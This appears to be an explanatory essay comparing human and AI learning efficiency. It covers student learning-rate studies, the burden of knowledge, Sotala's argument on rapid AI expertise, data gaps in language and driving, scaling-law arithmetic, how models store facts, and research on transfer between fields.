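The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. After the usual lectures and reading, students got only 65% of first attempts right on average. These starting levels varied widely, but learning rates varied much less. Students typically needed about seven attempts to master a skill. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report, in *The myth of the quick learner*, that students start and finish in different places but progress at the same rates.

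Others have found similar patterns. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali report strong support for the regularity from a large and varied sample, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells teaching software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examines more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course. Students with weaker maths started lower on maths-heavy topics but improved at almost the same rate as everyone else.

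The mathematics educator Justin Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that learning rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests, and that the method ignores anything students learn before the first practice question. Suppose two students know nothing about fractions. One understands most of the lesson and needs two exercises, while the other understands little and needs twelve. The model can give them the same learning rate and attribute the whole difference to their starting levels, although the first student learned faster.

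*The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* (Lee, Lichand and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the estimates depend on how many attempts each record contains. They might, because with only a few attempts per student, a model of this kind has little evidence about each student's rate and tends to pull all the rates towards the average.

The figure of seven attempts also comes from good conditions, since the software gave immediate feedback on small, well-defined skills and students had already had a lesson. Progress slows after the first attempts. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that average accuracy on pitch exercises in Chinese classrooms was 65.6% on the first attempt, 70.4% on the fifth and only 72.7% on the thirtieth. Some of the late gain may come from weaker students dropping out.

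If Koedinger and colleagues are even roughly right, much of what looks like fast learning comes from already knowing more. Marginal sample efficiency, the data needed to add one more skill, would then be more informative about people than any general measure of quickness. Given Skycak's objection, it is unclear how much of a head start comes from years of earlier learning and how much from an hour of listening to the teacher.

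### The burden of knowledge

A researcher has to learn a large part of a field before adding to it, and the field keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. If the burden is real, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams over time. In a 2009 paper, Jones found all three trends in American patents from 1975 to 1999. Each decade, the age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, inventors became about 6% less likely to switch fields, and team size grew by about 17%. In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones estimated that they began active research at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

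Jones also found that in fields where inventions built on more earlier work, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but were about the same age at their first patent. People seem to respond to a bigger field mainly by learning a smaller part of it, so the length of a training programme is a poor guide to the size of the field.

Each of these trends has other possible causes. Universities and employers may demand more qualifications than the work requires, which would delay a first patent, and cheap travel and email make large teams easier to run. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis tested one of these explanations using the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly made a large body of Soviet mathematics available in the West. Teams then grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. The burden of knowledge explains that difference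 more easily than email does, since email reached every subfield.

The amount people must learn to enter a field can also shrink. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that physicists did their Nobel-winning work unusually young in the 1920s and early 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new. This was probably because the new theory made much of the older physics less necessary, so a student of 25 could reach the frontier quickly. A learner that found better theories could reduce the amount it had to learn in the same way, at least in fields where a compact theory exists. Such a theory seems unlikely for a subject like the contract law of fifty countries.

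### Sotala's argument from human expertise

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) uses research on human experts to examine how quickly an AI could surpass them. The paper first defines expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best serve a goal, and intelligence as the ability to learn this from few observations. Experts make these predictions using mental representations, which are stored patterns that show what matters in a situation and what usually happens next.

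The psychologist Gary Klein gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for such a fire, and the lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement nobody knew about. The decision came from a mismatch between the scene and a pattern learned from earlier fires, although the lieutenant at first attributed it to extrasensory perception.

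People build such patterns through practice with feedback, but some jobs provide little feedback. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, accountants and livestock judges perform well, while court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. A weather forecaster repeats the same task every day and learns the answer by the next, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a new situation each time and may never find out who was right. Consistent with this, Macnamara and colleagues found that practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities.

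Sotala then gives reasons to think an AI could do better than people in both parts of expertise, running simulations and learning patterns.

Human mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. Yet a modest improvement in reasoning seems to help a lot. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, although they had no special expertise on most questions. One of them had to judge whether tests would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, and read about polonium testing until they could answer. This suggests that a good reasoner can sometimes learn just the part of a field needed to answer a question. An AI could do the same for many sub-questions at once.

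Sotala argues that people are unlikely to learn patterns at close to the maximum possible speed. The birth canal limits the size of the brain, energy use limits the number of cells, and nerve signals are slow. These limits are unrelated to how much can be learned from an example, so it would be a coincidence if they held people exactly at the point where further improvement stopped helping. Some people already learn faster than others from the same experience. Child prodigies, for instance, reach an adult professional's level without as many hours of training. That seems to conflict with the results of Koedinger and colleagues, but they studied small school skills with instant feedback, which may leave less room for differences than a concert repertoire does.

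The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that recorded material can also give feedback. Chess players spend more time on published grandmaster games than on playing opponents. They guess the next move, look it up and work out what they missed. An AI could do this with millions of records at once, including recordings of people interacting. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, but thinks an AI could gain a lot from the fields that are easiest to learn from records, such as mathematics and software security.

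Part of Sotala's argument has held up very well. Guessing the next move and checking it is close to what a language model does in pretraining, and AI has since become extremely strong in mathematics and security. Sotala also thought AI might learn from "superhumanly small" amounts of data, but current systems need far more text than a person does. The argument about biology gives a reason to expect room for improvement above the human level, but it doesn't estimate how much. Sotala's AI can also start with the easiest fields and become powerful without ever learning to run a chip factory.

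### Which human limits an AI would share

People take years to become experts partly because they sleep and tire after a few hours of concentrated practice. An AI that learned as much per hour as a trainee but never stopped would finish 20,000 hours of training in two years and three months instead of ten years.

Copying makes a bigger difference, because a company can train one AI system and run a thousand copies the next day. Every new lawyer, by contrast, starts law school knowing almost no law, and a retiring lawyer takes most of a career's experience out of the profession. The burden of knowledge would be much lighter for an AI that can be copied, because it has to learn the existing field only once. Human teams also lose time because members learn much of the same material separately and can share the rest only as fast as they write and read.

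Other limits come from the material being learned. No learner can improve at a task without feedback, or predict what the available evidence does not determine. An AI would have to wait as long as a lawyer does to see how a new contract clause turns out. But it could study the records of many thousands of old clauses that ended in disputes, while one lawyer sees only a few. So people get little feedback in their careers partly because each person sees so few cases.

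Nobody knows whether a third group of limits applies to a self-improving AI. The 2 bits per second, the small working memory and the seven attempts per skill were all measured in humans, and a different learning algorithm could do better or worse.

If a profession consists of about 50,000 patterns, as chess does, and a person needs seven attempts to learn each one, then very roughly they need 350,000 attempts with feedback. To fit these into 20,000 hours, a trainee would have to make one every three and a half minutes. An AI that learned equally well from each attempt, and could pool the experience of 1,000 people working at that pace, would have all 350,000 after each person had worked 20 hours. The extra people would help much less where each attempt depends on the result of the last.

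## How much data AI needs to learn a field

An AI could learn a profession very quickly by pooling the work of 1,000 people if it learned as much from each attempt as a person does. Current systems learn much less. Figures for the amount of data they use in language and driving range from about a hundred times a person's to 20 million times, depending on what is counted.

### Words heard and words read

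Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person hears and sees 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in 210 million words in 18 years, or about 280 million tokens, so the arithmetic is roughly right. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens is trained on about 36,000 times as much. The essay's "close to a million fold" difference holds only for models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

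*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a range for how many words people hear or read by age 20. A child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, and one who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million words by that age. A child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 words a month, or under 30 million by age 20, but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

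The table compares three language models with the 210 million words of an average adult.

| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of an adult's total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.5 trillion | 1,800 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion | 3,600 |
| Largest K2-Horizon runs (2026) | about 22 trillion | 79,000 |

The multiple has grown more than fortyfold in six years, because developers kept adding training text while the number of words people hear stayed about the same. But it overstates how inefficiently models learn, because part of the 79,000 reflects the breadth of what they learn. A model that has read much of the web knows something about hundreds of fields and dozens of languages. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and networks, doubts that anyone alive could come close to a language model on a quiz as broad as the ones developers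 use.

A fairer test is to give a model about as much text as a child gets. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on 10 million or 100 million words. Entrants have made good progress, especially on grammar. Many ordered the text from easy to hard, but this mostly didn't help. The winning design in the 2024 round learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Entries that used more computation that year tended to score higher.

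In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used even more computation, training models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of web text for a total of 960 passes. They saved many versions of the network, trained each one partly to imitate the version before it, and combined their predictions. The combined model did as well as an ordinary method would with 12.9 times as much text. Yet it answered only 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. Most teenagers, who have heard a similar number of words, would do much better. So breadth can't be the whole explanation, and current methods do learn less from the same amount of language than people do.

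### Hours on the road

The driving comparison has a more extreme version of the same problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast compares a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, it puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times).

Mileage allows a rough comparison between driving systems and human experience. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 8 million hours for Waymo and 400 million for Tesla. By comparison, a 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours.

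| | Multiple of 20 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 400,000 | 86 |
| Tesla | 20 million | 4,300 |

Counting childhood shrinks both multiples by a factor of more than 4,000. Only the figure for Tesla then falls in the essay's range.

Neither mileage figure measures training data exactly. Tesla doesn't train on every mile its customers drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies also want their cars to be much safer than a new driver, and much of their data goes toward handling rare events that a teenager has never faced. The comparison supports a gap of between a hundred and several thousand times in total experience, and a much larger gap in hours of actual driving.

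### Why a bigger model does not close the gap

Larger networks learn more from each token, so people may learn quickly because the brain is so big. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and Dwarkesh Podcast puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is a very loose assumption, the brain is about 20 times larger.

A formula from 2022 gives a way to test this. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarised the results as:

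L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data.
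- A, B, a and b are positive constants that the researchers chose to fit their results. The exponents a and b determine how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks. If a is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the first kind.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, then, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with about 1% less data. That swap lowers the parameter term by a percent of its value and raises the data term by b percent of its value. At the best possible split, called the compute-optimal point, the two changes cancel:

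a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a times as large as the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

Now suppose the number of parameters becomes infinite. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves without making the loss any worse. If D' is the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss as before, then:

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

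D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, this factor is 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again, which gave a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658 and a factor of 7.1. Dwarkesh Podcast's "factor of ~10" is a little high, but its conclusion still holds because the gap to explain is a factor of tens of thousands. A model 20 times larger than the compute-optimal one, like the brain in the loose comparison above, would need about a quarter of the data.

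By the same formula, a smaller model needs more data to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, a model less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size can never reach it, however much data it gets. This may matter for cars, where onboard memory limits the size of the model. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters stored at four bits each. If driving follows a similar formula, which nobody has shown, some of those 10 billion miles are needed only because the network is small.

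### Later versions of the formula

Researchers have never trained anything close to an infinitely large model. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the recovered runs because the formula fitted them badly, and these runs had the fewest tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a brain with 280 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses would have far fewer tokens per parameter than any of them.

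Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same weakness in two newer sets of training runs. The 2022 formula treats parameters and data as if each helped independently, and its errors were largest where a model had a lot of one and little of the other. They added a single exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

This cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The fitted k was below 1, which means extra parameters help less when data is scarce. Raising the bracket to a power doesn't change which combinations of N and D give equal loss, so the same expression for D/D' still applies. With the fitted constants, this expression gives a factor of 7.7 for one set of runs and 2.7 for the other. Fitting the older formula to the same two sets gives 14 and 8, so all four factors are far below 1,000.

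Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied models trained on many passes over a small collection of text. The 2022 formula fitted these models badly too. It implies that a shortage of text raises loss by the same amount in large and small models, but in the experiments the shortage raised loss more in large models.

With ordinary training settings, a bigger model can even do worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of several sizes on 200 million tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one because it had started to memorise its training text. They fixed this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which continually pulls parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. Larger models then did consistently better, though the improvement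 levelled off.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues then found that averaging the predictions of several models, each trained separately on the same 200 million tokens, helped more than making one model larger. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than they estimated a single model of unlimited size would do. They estimated that combining all their improvements would match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. Training one small model to imitate eight models kept most of the benefit.

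This weakens the argument from the formula in one respect. The factor of 7 or 8 is a limit for one training method, and the formula's constants change with the method. Developers had little reason to look for better methods while they could collect more text. Web text now grows by about 3% a year, according to figures Kim and colleagues cite, while the computation used for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year.

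Other recent gains are smaller. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both in the usual way and with some of the earlier words hidden, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) reports a gain equivalent to having 1.38 times as much text from a network that reuses computation from the previous token. When fresh text was unlimited, using the extra computation for a larger ordinary model worked about as well.

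In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested repeating and paraphrasing a fixed collection of text to get more training tokens. Each additional token was worth less than the last, and its value depended on the size of the model and the amount of original text.

One promising method has done badly in a careful test. Before a model reads any language, it practises predicting patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to a rule about their neighbours. Researchers hope this teaches it to spot hidden rules, and computers can generate unlimited practice data. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the reported benefit, a 5.4% improvement in a standard measure of prediction, but it vanished when they changed the random starting values in part of the network.

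For a fixed amount of computation, synthetic practice was never better than training only on ordinary text, even when that meant rereading the same 100 million tokens. Practice did help when it was added on top of 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The models also forgot what they had practised once they started training on language. Synthetic practice might still be useful to a learner with as little text as a person has, but this version doesn't remove the need for data.

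In the experiment most relevant to learning a new field, Kim and colleagues continued training an already trained model on mathematical web pages. Their method, which repeated the text and combined several models, did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, a saving they put at 17.5 times. The experiment measures marginal sample efficiency, and it suggests that much of the data usually required is needed because training is wasteful.

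The improved method still used four billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the 27 million or so in 50 large textbooks, the earlier rough estimate of a profession's reading. It also only had to beat the usual method, which is an easier test than matching a mathematics graduate.

### How models store facts

Experiments on how models store facts suggest that models need so much text because they have to see each fact many times, not because they run out of storage space.

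In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

John Morris and colleagues measured capacity differently in 2025. They trained hundreds of models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model got right had to come from memory. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they were close to capacity, then relied more on general patterns. The two capacity figures differ partly because the tasks differed, but they are close enough for a rough calculation.

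By the earlier estimate, a person stores about 144 million bits while learning a profession. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 72 million parameters to store that much. A model with 5 trillion parameters has room for nearly 70,000 such professions, so a lack of capacity is very unlikely to keep a leading model from learning contract law.

Repetition is more of a problem. Showing a model the 50 textbooks 1,000 times would take 27 billion tokens, about a hundred times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that large models can often recite whole pages they have trained on only once. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because they measured how much a model holds when it is close to full, and a large model has plenty of spare room. Reciting a page is also easier than using the information on it.

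In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues tracked how a language model learns facts by inserting invented ones into its training text and testing it as training went on. Each time the model trained on one of these facts, it became slightly more likely to complete it correctly, then lost part of that gain while training on other text. The model retained a fact if it appeared again before the model had forgotten it.

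This makes common knowledge easier to learn. The rule that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance appears on thousands of web pages in thousands of wordings, while one factory's fix for a leaking valve may appear in a single log entry. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training text was useless, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about one twentieth as much useful material as it did without the useless text. Labelling the good sources recovered much of the loss.

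A company can deal with some of this by repeating the log entry, rewording it or placing it in the model's input when needed. These methods use computing power rather than new information from the factory, so they can't supply a fact that nobody recorded.

### What explains the rest

The LessWrong essay that treats a teenager's childhood as pretraining argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and known limitations. Its four main causes are earlier learning, sensory data, the size of the brain, and training methods that developers know about but don't yet use at scale. Byrnes and Patel think something larger is missing.

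Earlier learning explains much of the difference in the driving comparison, as the mileage figures show. Experiments with games that keep people from using what they already know about objects also support this. But learning earlier in life can't explain the difference in the language totals, because those totals already count from birth.

Frank suggests that evolution may have given infants a head start, perhaps a basic grasp of objects, people and events. One objection, raised on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. Leading models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have found a good learning procedure, a useful initial layout for the brain and a set of drives such as curiosity. If that is the explanation, it is encouraging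 for people hoping to find a better algorithm, because whatever evolution found is short enough to fit in the genome.

Sensory data seems to be a weaker explanation than its volume suggests. By the LessWrong essay's estimate, the eyes of a 12-year-old have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains. Byrnes replies that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent, and so are deafblind people except where the missing senses are directly needed. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that most of what people see is repetitive, such as the same room for hours.

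Deafblind children can become intelligent, which is good evidence that people don't need a huge volume of sights and sounds to do so. Their other senses may still contribute, because they can touch things, move around and interact with other people. Frank thinks interaction may be important, since adults simplify what they say to children and respond to what the children do. A model is trained mostly on text written for somebody else. But children don't always choose their experience wisely, and many watch the same video hundreds of times.

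Brain size explains a factor of about 4 under the corrected formula, and the best new training method cuts the data needed by a factor of about 13 when the model learns from a child's amount of text. Multiplying the two gives about 50, which overstates their combined effect because the 13 already includes some benefit from using a large model. Dividing the 79,000-fold difference in language by 50 leaves a factor of roughly 1,500. Part of that is because a leading model knows far more subjects than any person, but nobody has measured how large that part is.

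*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that a network's size could matter much more than the formula implies. On this view, an enormous network trained on a small, varied collection of text, with very large adjustments at each step, might stop memorising and start generalising as people do. The proposal is presented as speculative, and testing it would take models with trillions of parameters.

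Byrnes's strongest argument is still that no existing algorithm can learn to drive the way a teenager does. If one could, car companies would presumably have used it, because that would have been much easier than what they did. The LessWrong essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving data. He or she gave this a 60% chance. The larger algorithm would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

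Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life but several hundred times a teenager's driving practice. So even if the author's guess is right, the system would need less total experience than a person but far more driving experience. The author also accepted that a few ideas are still missing, particularly for learning continuously from new experience. Byrnes's argument shows that brains can do something current algorithms can't, but not how hard that ability would be to reproduce.

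Byrnes and the LessWrong essay differ more on how much computation a better method would need, and so on whether a company would need more chips. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could eventually learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. According to the LessWrong essay, most further savings in data will probably require more computation for each example, as they did for Kim and colleagues and for Mandal and colleagues. Both views allow the data requirement to fall a long way.

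Patel's remaining point, that models also need too much data for each additional skill, matters most for contract law and chip manufacturing. Childhood and evolution are weaker explanations here, because a pretrained model has also learned a great deal before it starts on a new skill. Patel's evidence is mainly the number of experts AI companies hire for each skill. He also cites robotics, where a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train models for complex, open-ended work. Hiring is an indirect measure of how much data a model needs, since a company that can afford hundreds of experts has little reason to find out whether ten would be enough. Models can also learn some things very quickly, such as how to use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

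The mathematics experiment is the closest to a direct measurement, and its improved method still needed roughly 150 times as much data as a shelf of textbooks contains. If the same factor applied to work experience, which nobody has tested, an AI would need 3 million hours of records to match a professional's 20,000 hours. A thousand people working full time would produce those records in a year and a half, but if the factor were 10,000, they would need a century.

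## What learning one field does for the next

If an AI had already learned nine tenths of what it needs to run a chip factory from other fields, it would need records only for the last tenth. One premise of the argument that better algorithms are not enough is that little carries over from one field to the next. Lenat and Feigenbaum based that premise on handwritten rules, but psychologists have tested it on people since 1901, and AI researchers have more recently measured how much carries over in language models.

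### Identical elements

Nineteenth-century teachers often defended Latin and geometry by saying that they trained the mind for everything else. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth doubted this, and tested it on much smaller skills. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses they were far more accurate, and they then guessed the areas of other shapes of similar size. Almost all had improved less on the new shapes than on rectangles like those they had practised with, and some had not improved at all.

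Even among the rectangles, practice helped with some sizes more than others. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth calculated odds of about 7 to 1 that the jumps in this person's results were not all due to chance, and much higher odds for four of the six sets of results they examined.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded in 1901 that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. For example, someone might judge the area of a triangle by comparing it with a remembered rectangle of 49 square centimetres. One participant noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it with every shape. This was the only participant who improved at least as much on unfamiliar shapes as on practised ones.

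The theory has held up well, but it doesn't specify in advance what counts as an element. An element can be a fact or a habit as general as checking for bias, so it is easy to explain any result afterwards. Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured only how well people did a second task, and that training might make the task quicker to learn without changing their performance.

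For an AI entering a new field, the speed of learning matters most. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents with a similar aim, who wanted pupils to be able to keep learning on their own after they left. In 1999 the psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz discussed a case in which fifth-graders and college students all wrote poor plans for saving the bald eagle. By the usual test of transfer, the college students' extra years of schooling had not helped. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would need to find out, the children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles. The college students would probably have learned the subject faster.

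### A solution people had just read

A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and a ray that can destroy it. At full strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue in its path, and at low strength it does nothing to the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), only 8% of a group who worked on the problem without help thought of this.

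Gick and Holyoak had other participants first memorise three stories, supposedly for a memory test. In one, a general must capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under any large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. A few minutes later, the participants were given the tumour problem. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 participants solved it. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did, and probably only one of those 3 used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well.

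These groups were small, but the pattern recurred in later experiments. According to Pedone and colleagues (2001), typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% solve it with a story from a distant field, and another 50% solve it once they get a hint. Reading the story while working on the problem doesn't help much either. When Gick and Holyoak interrupted people working on the tumour problem and had them memorise the general's story, just 35% solved it before the hint.

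People can have the knowledge they need and still not use it, because nothing prompts them to think of it. A learner may do poorly on a new task because it has no relevant experience, which more data would fix, or because it fails to notice that its experience is relevant, in which case a hint is enough.

### Chess, music and memory exercises

People took one specific idea from the general's story. Some researchers have hoped that demanding activities do much more, strengthening the mind as a whole, so that a child who learns chess also gets better at mathematics. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. (A standard deviation is the typical distance between a score and the average.) But bright children may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

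Experiments can separate the two explanations. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled the results of studies that taught children chess or music or gave them memory exercises. Children who had music lessons gained 0.25 standard deviations more on tests of other abilities than children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 more than children who took up another new activity. For memory exercises, the corresponding figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Most of the apparent benefit therefore probably came from the novelty of the lessons and the expectation of improving. Almost none of the chess studies included a comparison group that took up another activity.

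The memory exercises did help with other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the tasks are closely related. Far transfer is the effect of learning one field on another that is only loosely related, such as algebra on Chinese. In *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022), the same two psychologists combined analyses covering 21,968 participants and added video games and games that involve exercise. Average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations before adjustment. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for positive results being more likely to get published.

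This is strong evidence that practicing a particular skill doesn't improve general ability. It also fits Chase and Simon's research on chess, since recognizing 50,000 arrangements of chess pieces doesn't help with algebra. The evidence is much less relevant to a physicist who moves into chemistry and already understands heat and energy.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) against giving a single figure for far transfer, because transfer can be far in some ways and near in others. Of the nine dimensions they listed, three describe what transfers: how general the skill is, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or approach, and whether people must recognise for themselves that the skill applies. The other six compare the situations in which the skill is learned and used, by subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form, such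 as writing or speech.

On this scheme, Gick and Holyoak's experiment tests far transfer only in subject. Participants moved from a war problem to a medical one, but they did so within minutes and on paper both times. A law graduate's first negotiation is still about contracts, but the purpose, the people involved and the format have all changed, and the client can interrupt. A language model that has read thousands of contracts would face much the same change in its first negotiation. Barnett and Ceci found that researchers had left many such combinations untested.

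### A video game without familiar objects

Adults rarely meet anything completely new, so it is hard to tell how much of their fast learning is transfer. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made some of players' prior knowledge unusable. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it so that players could no longer recognise the objects, but kept the layout and rules the same. A new group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

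| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Same textures, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these cues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

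Knowing that keys open doors saved people some time, but more general knowledge saved more. The single changes that slowed people most were hiding which things were objects and breaking the rule that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version of the game, people moved almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with 3 times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, so the 20 minutes reported for finishing that version may be an underestimate.

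For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, or which surfaces could hold the player, made no significant difference to its performance, because it had no prior knowledge of either. The program took about 4 million key presses to solve an early version of the small game, with either normal or altered graphics. People needed 3,000 with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the altered ones.

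The experiment explains only part of people's advantage over the program. Hiding every cue made people about 11 times slower in the larger game, but they had been more than 1,000 times faster than the program in the small one. With the new graphics, people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal, and this knowledge must account for some of the remaining difference. A better learning algorithm may account for the rest, but the experiment can't separate the two.

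Other evidence favours prior knowledge. In the LessWrong discussion between Byrnes and the sample-efficiency essay's author, a reader pointed to a 2021 program that learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. Its designers had built in basic assumptions about objects, physics and goals. Another reader objected that the program was not a neural network, so it doesn't show that a network could acquire the same assumptions from data.

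Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made another game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Transfer in language models

For a network, researchers can control everything it has learned before. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used this to express transfer as an amount of data. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and others first on English text and then on Python. They then asked how much more Python a model without the English would have needed to predict Python equally well. For small amounts of Python, the answer followed a simple formula:

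D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the data transferred, the extra characters of Python that the earlier training was worth.
- D_F is the number of characters of Python that the model did train on.
- N is its number of parameters.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For English to Python, they are 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

A model with 40 million parameters that trains on 300,000 characters of Python, about as many as there are in a short novel, gives:

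19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

By the formula, training on English text was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had seen. In Hernandez and colleagues' own graph of this case, the factor is nearer 1,000, so the formula is accurate only to within about a factor of two here.

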